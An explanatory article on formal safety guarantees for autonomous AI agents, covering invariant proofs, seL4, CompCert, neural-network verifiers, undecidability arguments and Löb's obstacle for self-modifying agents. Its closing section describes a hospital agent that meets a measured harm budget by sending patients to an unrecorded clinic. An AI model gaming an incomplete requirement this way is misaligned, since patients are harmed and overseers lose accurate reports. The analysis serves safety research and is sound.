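# Formal safety requirements for general autonomous AI agents

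## What is a formal safety guarantee, and what is a general optimising agent?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a stated requirement. Engineers write the requirement, or specification, in a language exact enough that every behaviour of the system either meets it or breaks it, and then prove that none breaks it. A proof covers all of a program's inputs, while testing tries only some of them. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy traces program proof to work by Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. He dates model checking, in which a computer searches through the states that a system can reach, to the early 1980s. Chip designers now use such methods routinely, but most software engineers do not, mainly because the proofs take so much labour.

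Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked whether such guarantees could extend to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to agents, which are systems that choose their own actions, step by step, to bring about some outcome. Answering this requires a clear idea of both the guarantee and the agent. The guarantee is easiest to understand from a program small enough to prove correct in a few lines.

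### A rule that a pump cannot break

Take an infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug into a patient's vein, and suppose that this one may deliver at most 40 mg in any 24 hours. Its controller keeps a log of the doses and the times at which it gave them. A variable, total, holds the sum of the logged doses from the past 24 hours. When somebody requests a dose of d milligrams, the controller makes one check: if d is zero or more and total + d is at most 40, the pump delivers the dose and the controller logs it. Otherwise nothing happens. (The example pretends that a dose arrives all at once.)

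The safety rule is then the statement total ≤ 40. We prove it by showing that it is an invariant, which means that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. At the start the log is empty, so total is 0, and 0 ≤ 40. It remains to show that if total ≤ 40 at some later moment, it is still ≤ 40 after any step that can happen next.

- The controller accepts a request. The new total is total + d, which the check has just found to be at most 40.
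- The controller refuses a request. The total stays as it was.
- Time passes. Old doses drop out of the 24-hour window, and since no logged dose is negative, the total can only fall or stay the same.

The pump starts in a state that satisfies the rule, and no event can take it from such a state to one that breaks the rule, so every state it reaches satisfies the rule.

The test that d is zero or more is needed because, without it, a garbled request for −20 mg passes the check and brings total to −20. A request for 60 mg then passes too, because −20 + 60 = 40, and the patient receives 60 mg at once. An attempt to prove this faulty version safe would fail at the case in which time passes, because total jumps to 60 when the −20 leaves the window.

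The proof holds whatever doses people request, in any order and however often. A pump that accepts requests from 0 to 40 mg in steps of 0.1 mg has 401 possible requests, so there are about 10^26 sequences of ten requests. No test programme will run all of these, but the proof covers them and every longer sequence.

The theorem only covers a number in a computer's memory, though. To conclude that the patient receives a safe dose, an engineer has to assume that the motor delivers what the controller logs, that the clock is right, that the bag holds the labelled concentration and that nobody gives the same drug by syringe. The engineer also has to assume that the total is correct when the pump starts. If a pump loses its log in a power cut, it restarts with total = 0, and the invariant still holds while the patient receives a double dose.

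### System, specification, model

Formal verification generally aims to show that a system S meets a specification φ (the Greek letter phi) in a model M. For the pump, S is the controller's code, φ is the 40 mg rule, and M describes everything outside the code that the proof relies on. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure that takes these three inputs and returns yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the rule, such as the requests for −20 and 60 mg. Some tools also provide a proof with a yes.

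The simplest version of the form has only a program and a property. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to take turns, with the property that it never deadlocks, meaning that its parts never get stuck waiting for each other forever. For systems that react to their surroundings, engineers often add a description of those surroundings to make the assumptions explicit. Every guarantee is conditional on that description. If M is wrong, the pump may still overdose someone even though the proof is valid.

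Engineers often write φ in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run of a system unfolds. Two rules for the pump show how it works:

- G (total ≤ 40). The letter G means "at every moment", so this is a "never" rule: the total never exceeds 40.
- (¬infuse) W confirm. The sign ¬ means "not" and W means "unless and until", so this is an "A before B" rule: no infusion happens before a nurse has confirmed the patient's identity. If nobody ever confirms it, the pump must stay off for ever.

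*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to verify agents that run on large language models (LLMs), gives a software example of the same ordering pattern, in which authentication must precede data access. The invariant method handles ordering rules too. A designer can add a variable, confirmed, that starts as false and becomes permanently true when the nurse confirms, and let the pump infuse only when it is true. The invariant is then "if the pump has ever infused, confirmed is true".

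A pump that never delivers anything satisfies both rules. Rules that forbid actions therefore need to be paired with a rule that requires one, for instance that the pump eventually delivers a dose for every permitted request.

### The same argument at the scale of real software

The argument used for the pump has also been applied to programs thousands of lines long, such as seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that their kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification, about a third as long, allows. They used an intermediate description, showing that every step of the code matches a step of that description, and that every step of the description matches a step of the specification. The match between the states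 at each pair of levels is an invariant, because it is true at the start and each step preserves it.

Along the way, the team proved more than 150 other invariants, such as that every memory reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The model allows user programs to behave in any way, so the theorem holds whether they are benign, buggy or malicious. It follows that the kernel never crashes and every call to it finishes, as long as the assumptions hold.

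In 2009 those assumptions included the correctness of the C compiler, the hardware, the handwritten assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to access control and to the binary code, so it no longer assumes a correct compiler on supported platforms (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). The project's current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, still includes the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code. It also includes devices that write directly to memory, and the confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

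The seL4 project reports that more than fifteen years of testing and use have revealed no functional defect in the verified code, and small defects in every class of unverified code. That is about what one would hope for from a proof, since the defects were in code the proof assumes to be correct. However, a proof cannot remove errors from the specification. Klein and colleagues raise the cynic's objection that the implementation now has precisely the bugs of its specification, and answer that the specification is at least easier to get right because it is shorter and simpler.

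The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. The proof was 200,000 lines long and written for Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that helps a person build a proof and checks every step). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take only 6 person-years.

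A bug in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can invalidate what engineers have proved about the source. Proofs like the one for seL4 have this gap, and the CompCert compiler closes it. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy proved that if a source program runs with some well-defined behaviour B, the compiled program also runs with behaviour B. "Behaviour" covers whether the program stops and the full record of its inputs and outputs. Each of the compiler's 14 passes preserves behaviour, so Leroy could prove this for each pass separately and combine the results. The development took 3 person-years and 42,000 lines for the proof assistant Coq, 76 per cent of which were correctness proof.

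One of CompCert's passes assigns a program's variables to the processor's few registers, which is a hard problem. The code that solves it is unverified, but a small verified checker tests each solution and stops the compilation if it finds an error. This takes less work than verifying the solver. Leroy also points out that a compiler that rejects every program would count as verified, which is the same problem as with the pump that never delivers.

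Users of CompCert must still trust the formal definitions of the two languages, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running program, and Coq itself. Leroy thinks the definitions are perhaps the most delicate of these, since no proof can show that a formal definition of C matches what programmers mean by C. Outside testing supports the verified part. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which the seL4 project quotes, reports about six CPU-years of testing on CompCert. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler tested in which this work could find no wrongly compiled code.

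AI is now reducing the labour that formal proofs require. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7, the lemmas (intermediate theorems) of Iris, a proof library for programs whose parts share memory while they run. A single lemma can take an expert days. The agent wrote a proof and Coq checked it. If the check failed, the agent received the error and tried again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas of the four core modules, whereas earlier automatic systems had managed between 12 and 48 per cent on mostly easier material. Iris and its proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training, but even allowing for that, the effort per proof has fallen greatly.

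The people who built Iris had already stated every lemma, so the experiment is evidence about the effort of proving things, not of deciding what to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar saving on new code. AI agents wrote and verified security software with roughly 20 to 40 times less supervision effort than comparable work by hand. Tests against known answers, trials with other software and human review found defects that the prover could not detect. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran a verified version of the compression library zlib on generated inputs and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, on which the verified code depends. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) still describes proof development on seL4 as largely human-driven. Kleppmann expects AI to bring verification into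 ordinary software engineering, and recent results support him, but somebody would still have to write φ and M even if proofs became much easier to produce.

### An agent that pursues an objective

A general optimising agent is a system that chooses actions, over many steps and in many domains, to bring about outcomes that score highly on some objective. It is general in that it works on tasks its designers never listed. It is autonomous in that it decides the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It optimises by comparing how well the results of possible courses of action would score and taking the best it can find.

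These properties come in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. A chess program optimises hard and picks its own moves, but it can only play chess. A language model that answers single questions is general, but a person decides what to do with the answers. LLM agents, which combine searches, messages and commands to complete a task, have some of each property, and companies already use them in software engineering, healthcare and customer service. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and conclude that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for such agents at the level of whole tasks.

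The standard mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- states s, the ways the world can be;
- actions a, the things the agent can do;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores taking action a in state s.

The agent's policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real agents rarely see the whole state, so *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) uses a more general model, in which the policy picks each action based on everything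 the agent has perceived and done.

For example, a hospital might tell such an agent to shorten its waiting list for surgery without harming patients. The state includes who is waiting, how ill they are, and which surgeons and theatres are free. The agent can book operations, write to patients and change rotas. The transitions describe how illnesses progress and how people respond. If the reward each day is minus the number of names on the list, removing ten patients who failed to answer a letter increases the reward as much as treating ten, and it is quicker. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop tracking a goal once something optimises it.

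The other half of the instruction could become a specification, such as that the probability of the agent's actions harming any patient within a year is at most one in ten thousand. Once the policy and the transition probabilities are fixed, that probability has a definite value, which a verifier can try to compute or bound. So the form "S meets φ in M" applies to the agent unchanged, with the policy as S, the states and transitions as M and the harm bound as φ, but these parts are hard to write down.

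### The pump and the hospital

Only an incoming number or a clock tick can affect the pump's controller from outside. The latest version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about the traditional successes of formal verification, where the environment can influence the system only through a well-defined interface. The hospital agent, however, reads referral letters, emails and complaints, and its actions change what arrives next.

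The verification of seL4 allows the outside world to do anything, which works because a kernel can protect its own data whatever a user program does. The same assumption is too permissive for a hospital model. If doctors may do anything in reply to an email, every email can lead to a death, and the verifier rejects every policy, including the good ones. Seshia and colleagues expect models that allow too much to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

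The pump's rule, total ≤ 40, constrains one of the program's own variables. Harm to a patient is not a variable in any program, because it happens in the patient's body, perhaps months after the agent moved an appointment, and the hospital's records capture it late or never. The pump's logged doses can also differ from the drug that reaches the vein, but an engineer can test the few assumptions needed to relate the two. For the hospital agent, most of the problem is relating the program's data to what happens to patients. Rules about actions, such as "never cancel an appointment marked urgent", avoid this problem because a program can check them. Jilk separates such rules from judgements by consequences, and notes that consequences are what people worry about. An agent could keep every appointment marked urgent and still do harm through its choice of which ones to mark.

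Anyone can read the code of the pump's controller, and the designers of seL4 went further and shaped the kernel to make the proof easier. They kept interrupts mostly disabled while the kernel runs. They also moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel, so they had to prove only that the mechanism works, not that any allocation policy makes sense. The hospital agent consists almost entirely of the kind of judgement they moved out. If it runs on a neural network, its code is a fairly short stretch of arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted and no programmer chose.

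### Where the narrow method breaks

Seshia and colleagues listed five challenges for verified AI, mostly with self-driving cars in mind, but the list also fits the hospital agent well. Three of the challenges concern the inputs M, φ and S, one concerns the verifier, and one concerns how engineers design the system.

- Environment modelling. The designers of a self-driving car may be unable even to list the variables that matter in city traffic, and M has to include people, whose behaviour varies. Engineers can learn transition probabilities from data, but the results are estimates, so the verifier has to treat the model itself as uncertain. The research programme known as guaranteed safe AI, which seeks to bound an agent's effects by means of an explicit world model, depends on progress here.
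- Formal specification. A camera module that must tell pedestrians from other objects would need a formal definition of a pedestrian, and "harm" is no easier. Specifications in logic are traditionally true or false of a given run, while machine learning works with scores that designers trade off against each other. Often a set of labelled examples is the only statement of correct behaviour that anybody has.
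- Modelling systems that learn. The networks in the authors' own driving examples had up to 60 million parameters, which already gives a verifier an enormous space to search. Some systems also go on learning in use, and a proof about Monday's policy need not hold for Tuesday's.
- Computational engines. Most verification tools answer yes-or-no questions, whereas the hospital's harm bound is a question about probability. Large proofs also depend on splitting a system into parts and proving each against its own specification, as Leroy did with CompCert's passes. That approach stalls when a part, such as the one that reads referral letters, has no specification.
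- Correct-by-construction design. Instead of checking a finished system, engineers would build one that satisfies φ from the outset. For a learned component this means choosing the training data, the structure of the network and the training method with the specification in view. Seshia and colleagues also know of no theory that tells engineers when they can safely combine several learned components.

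On the last item, the latest version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* cautions that a proof of unconditionally safe operation is probably out of reach for systems this complex, even with every problem of specification and verification solved, because some situations will always fall outside any guarantee. It therefore calls for designs that can also tolerate faults and recover from errors while running.

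## Can the agent's own program be verified?

Even with an agreed formal definition of harm and a correct model of what every action leads to, the hospital agent's own program would still need to be verified. A verifier would take the program's code and return yes if the program never causes harm and no if it sometimes does. Several papers use a 1953 theorem about computer programs to argue that no such verifier can exist for a sufficiently general AI.

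### Why no procedure can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice later extended this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long.

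*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to harm. Suppose we had a perfect harm detector, which always finishes and returns "true" exactly when running a given program on a given input would hurt somebody. Suppose we also want to know whether an arbitrary program T halts on an arbitrary input I.

1. Write a short program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anybody, and then calls a routine that harms people.
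2. If T halts on I, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets there.
3. So the detector returns "true" for HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I.

A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty more directly. Suppose a verifier V is always right. One can then write a program that runs its own copy of V on the program's code and does the opposite of the verdict. (A program can get its own code, for instance by copying it from memory.) If V returns "safe", the program does something unsafe, and if V returns "unsafe", it behaves safely. Either verdict is wrong, so no such V exists.

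These arguments cover all programs, most of which are not intelligent. To apply them to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let such a machine act, and that the error rate can at best be made small but not zero.

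One might object that real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle search every state. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to answer this objection with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can certify that a property holds across all possible finite configurations. The paper, a single-author preprint, applies classical theorems to an idealised AGI that can compute anything computable and rewrite itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search settles the matter for any one fixed configuration, although in the worst case the search is hopelessly slow. A hospital runs its agent on one configuration, so the result about all configurations matters there only if the agent may rebuild itself freely.

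### Programs built to be proved

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but an engineer only has to be right about one program and can choose which one to write. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made this point soon after the harm-detector paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, answers the halting problem in the same way, arguing that nobody needs to verify general software because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable.

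Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

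The assumption is also weaker than it looks. A machine can simulate any program and still have provable limits if the simulation has no access to the harmful operation. seL4, for example, runs arbitrary user programs within provable limits. HaltHarm is unpredictable because it was designed to make a harmful routine depend on the outcome of an arbitrary computation.

A verifier can also be conservative, rejecting some harmless programs so that it never approves a harmful one. In the toy language of the proof, it could reject every program that contains a call to the harmful routine. It would then reject even a harmless program whose only such call comes after an infinite loop. Rice's theorem allows this kind of verifier because it rules out only verifiers that classify every program correctly.

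Melo and colleagues turn the reply into a method for building systems. The method starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. This is the same invariant argument used for the pump, applied to construction steps instead of moments in time. Their simplest example is a model that always halts, followed by a "judge" function that checks each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default.

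Halting is the difficult part. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, so engineers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may never end, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or other mechanism to force the whole system into a final state after a limited time. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. They stress that halting only makes alignment decidable, and that a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

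These measures make the agent somewhat less general. It cannot run indefinitely, and the default outputs are less useful than the ones they replace. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that must prove each action safe before taking it has to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long. Someone also has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. But no theorem determines how large these drawbacks are. It is an engineering question whether a program that people can prove safe could also manage a surgical waiting list, and so far the programs that come closest to such work are neural networks.

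### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Neural networks are hard to verify because they have too many possible inputs to check one by one, not because the problem is undecidable. A standard network computes its output with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts, and trying every input would settle any question about its outputs. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so a practical verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

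One example is a very small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

- Bounding. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 2. This is true but too weak, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which no input can bring about.
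- Splitting. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 1. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each neuron whose state the bounds don't determine can double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could produce about 10^15 cases. Good verifiers therefore work mostly on tightening the bounds, so that they seldom need to split. α,β-CROWN, which won this year's verification competition, bounds each neuron with linear functions, which lose less information than fixed numbers. It adjusts those functions to make the final bound as tight as it can.

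Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the tasks that 13 tools attempted in July. Some examples:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Conditions on the advice given over ranges of five flight variables |
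| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

A task can appear in this table even if no tool solved it. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of the code.

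One new set of tasks shows roughly where the limit lies. It uses networks trained specifically to be easy to verify, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The best network labelled 84 per cent of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66 per cent, meaning that for this share of the images it provably kept the correct label when every colour value could shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. Each proof covers up to 5^3072 different images, or about 10^2,147, but the guarantee is missing for about a fifth of the images the network gets right. With shifts of up to 8 steps, a network trained for that range had an ordinary accuracy of 57 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35 per cent. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate but had a lower certified accuracy, 60 per cent, and α,β-CROWN, which had 1,000 seconds per image, ran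 out of time on 14 per cent of the images instead of 7.

The verifiers are also programs with bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so an answer very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as Leroy's compiler does for its register allocation.

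Even if tools could verify larger networks faster, the properties they prove would still fall short of "no harm". A typical task is to check whether every input in a box gives an output that meets a condition, after a single pass through the network. The letters that a hospital might receive do not form a box. For the sentence classifier, researchers made one by rewording each sentence automatically, using a separate language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drawing the smallest box around the results. The proof covers every point in the box, but a patient's own wording may land outside it. The tools also do not verify the language model that produces the numbers.

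The output requirement is even harder to specify, because harm to a patient, unlike a changed label, can't be stated as a condition on the network's output numbers. An agent also runs its network thousands of times, and each action affects the next input. Verifiers can handle such loops if engineers build the system's dynamics into the network being verified. One family of tasks does this for nine standard control problems with two to six state variables each, and the verifier must check whether a safety certificate holds throughout a bounded state space. A comparable proof for the hospital agent would need a model of the hospital in the same form.

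### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Most of the image proofs are local, meaning that each covers only the neighbourhood of one test image. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove something about a network's behaviour on all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's numbers, which algorithm it has learned. Their idea was that understanding the algorithm should make a much shorter proof possible.

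Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and a single attention head, the part that decides which inputs to draw on. The networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, which gives an exact proof of accuracy and takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

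The team inspected the weights and found a simple method. The head gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates. The team used part of this knowledge to show that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the more complicated ones. Checking only the simple inputs took about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent.

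Shorter proofs, which relied on more of the interpretation, guaranteed much less. The networks are almost never wrong, but a proof that took 2^21 operations guaranteed only 70 per cent accuracy, and the most compact types guaranteed around 30 per cent. Without the team's special techniques, some versions proved almost nothing. Across the 102 proof strategies, bounds tended to be tighter where the interpretation matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks, which may be its most useful application at present.

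Gross and colleagues attribute much of the loss to what they call structureless noise, the small errors that the interpretation leaves in each part of the network. These errors mostly don't add up in practice, but nobody knows a short explanation of why, so a proof has to assume the worst combination. When the team approximated three of the matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The problem would presumably be much worse in a network with many layers. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of the typical case, which might work better but would not provide the kind of guarantee that the pump has.

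The theorem also concerns average accuracy. An accuracy of 95 per cent over equally likely inputs doesn't show which inputs fail, and an agent, or somebody who sends it messages, may steer towards those inputs. The method can use any formally specified score in place of accuracy, so it could in principle address safety, but somebody would have to supply the score and the distribution of inputs.

### Agents that change themselves or build successors

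Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a guarantee of safety still holds after an agent rewrites itself. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version, and proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the new version has the same safety status as the old one. From this he concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the present version is known to be safe.

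That conclusion does not follow, as Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer on every input, and his rule turns every program into one that answers on no input except possibly 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, which is trivial to predict. The undecidable question here is whether the present version is safe, and the conclusion assumes that it is. The conclusion does hold for some other rules, such as one where the next version starts by running an arbitrary program that the present one has picked. But Alfonseca and colleagues make the same assumption, and a designer can again decline to build such a system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem no longer applies once designers limit an agent to a suitable fixed set of changes, although he expects the agent to lose some capacity for self-improvement.

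An agent that itself relies on proofs faces a subtler problem. Suppose the hospital agent books an operation only after proving, in some formal system T, that the booking is safe. It now plans to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot justify this handover, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that if T proves "□φ implies φ", then T also proves φ. So T can prove that a statement is true if T proves it only when T can prove the statement anyway. The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

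1. Suppose T proves "□φ implies φ" but does not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to T as an extra axiom produces a consistent system, T′.
2. T′ contains "not φ" and can prove "□φ implies φ", so it proves "not □φ", which means that T does not prove φ.
3. T′ would be inconsistent exactly if T proved φ. So T′ has in effect proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result a consistent system cannot do this, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

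Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, summarise the theorem informally: a consistent system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), describes the consequence for agents. The hospital agent does not know which bookings its successor will consider, so it has to approve the successor's rule as a whole. For every booking b, it needs to prove in T that if T proves b safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every booking is safe, including the lethal ones. So an agent with a sound T cannot approve the handover on these grounds, even though the successor would apply the same standard.

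Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss one partial answer, which is to let the successor use a weaker system. If the agent's own system is T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can approve one that uses a weaker system, and so on. The chain ends after as many handovers as there were extra axioms at the start. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, which is a drawback for an agent meant to improve itself.

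Another approach uses probability instead of proof. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future estimates. Its guarantees hold in the long run but do not limit how wrong the estimates can be at a given time, so the algorithm cannot yet verify a particular successor.

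An engineer can also avoid this obstacle in two ways. Löb's theorem is a problem for an agent whose only evidence about its successor is that the successor will act on proofs. If the agent can prove directly that the successor's code meets φ, as people did for the pump and for seL4, it does not need "□φ implies φ". Alternatively, people can approve the successor themselves, and they can assume that T is sound, as users of Coq assume that Coq is. Both options require proofs about the successor's code, and nobody yet knows how to produce them for a large neural network.

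## Why does a strong optimiser defeat an incomplete requirement?

Proving that an agent's program meets a requirement is only useful if the requirement covers the harm people care about, and requirements for open-ended work usually leave something out. If a safety rule for a pump omits a situation, the omission does damage only if that situation happens to arise. An optimising agent, however, compares many plans and takes the one that scores best, so if the best-scoring plans cause harm that the requirement fails to rule out, the agent will find them.

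### Rules for early planning agents

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to write such requirements. In one example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni gave planning programs two formal rules to prevent this.

- dont-disturb(C). If condition C holds for some item at the start, it must still hold for that item after every action. For the disk, C could be "file f still exists or is on tape".
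- restore(C). If C holds for an item at the start, it must hold again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires otherwise. An agent may unpack a compressed file to search it, but then has to compress it again.

A dont-disturb rule overrides a human order, and a human order overrides a restore rule. Both kinds of rule resemble the pump's invariant, except that C need not be true of everything at the start. The agent only has to avoid adding violations, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb rule, and no set of these rules can be contradictory.

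The planner compares each action's effects with every rule before adding the action to its plan. If deleting a file would break a rule, the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order. The check is fast because Weld and Etzioni kept the rule language simple.

They also assumed that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that nothing else changes it and that every action has a predictable result, none of which is true in a hospital. They left open how to relax those assumptions, how to handle trade-offs and whether such rules are the right way to represent harm at all. Trade-offs alone would make a simple rule unworkable for the hospital agent. Every operation carries some risk, so "never make a patient worse" would forbid surgery.

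### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process allows trade-offs by permitting a limited amount of expected harm. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a limit d and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The task is still to maximise the expected total reward, but only among policies that keep the expected value of c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + … at or below d.

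The limit applies to the average cost, so with d = 1, a policy that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a cost of 1,000 is barely acceptable. The designer may not have intended this, but the requirement is explicit and a verifier can check it against a model.

Suppose the hospital agent has three plans for shortening the waiting list. Reward is the number of patients treated, in hundreds. True harm is the expected number of patients seriously injured, and measured cost is the expected number of injuries in the hospital's records. The limit is d = 1.

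| Plan | Reward | Measured cost | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hire extra staff and open the theatres for longer | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B: skip some checks before surgery | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| C: skip the same checks and move patients to an outside clinic within hours | 13.9 | 0.2 | 3 |

Without a limit, the agent picks B. The limit rules out B, so the agent picks C, which injures just as many patients, but mostly at the clinic, where the hospital doesn't record them. This lowers its reward by only 0.1. If the agent can randomise, it earns slightly more than with C alone by picking B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7. The measured cost is then exactly 1, and the true harm is still 3.

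A verifier would be right to approve C, since 0.2 is less than 1. C passes by a wider margin than A, the only plan that keeps true harm within the limit. The agent doesn't need to know that it is hiding anything. It has done what the designers asked by finding the plan with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint.

### Why a wider search finds more plans like C

The hospital could add the clinic's records to the measure, but the next-best plan might then be to send patients straight home. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". When designers forbid one way of scoring well, the best remaining option is often a very similar one that the ban doesn't cover.

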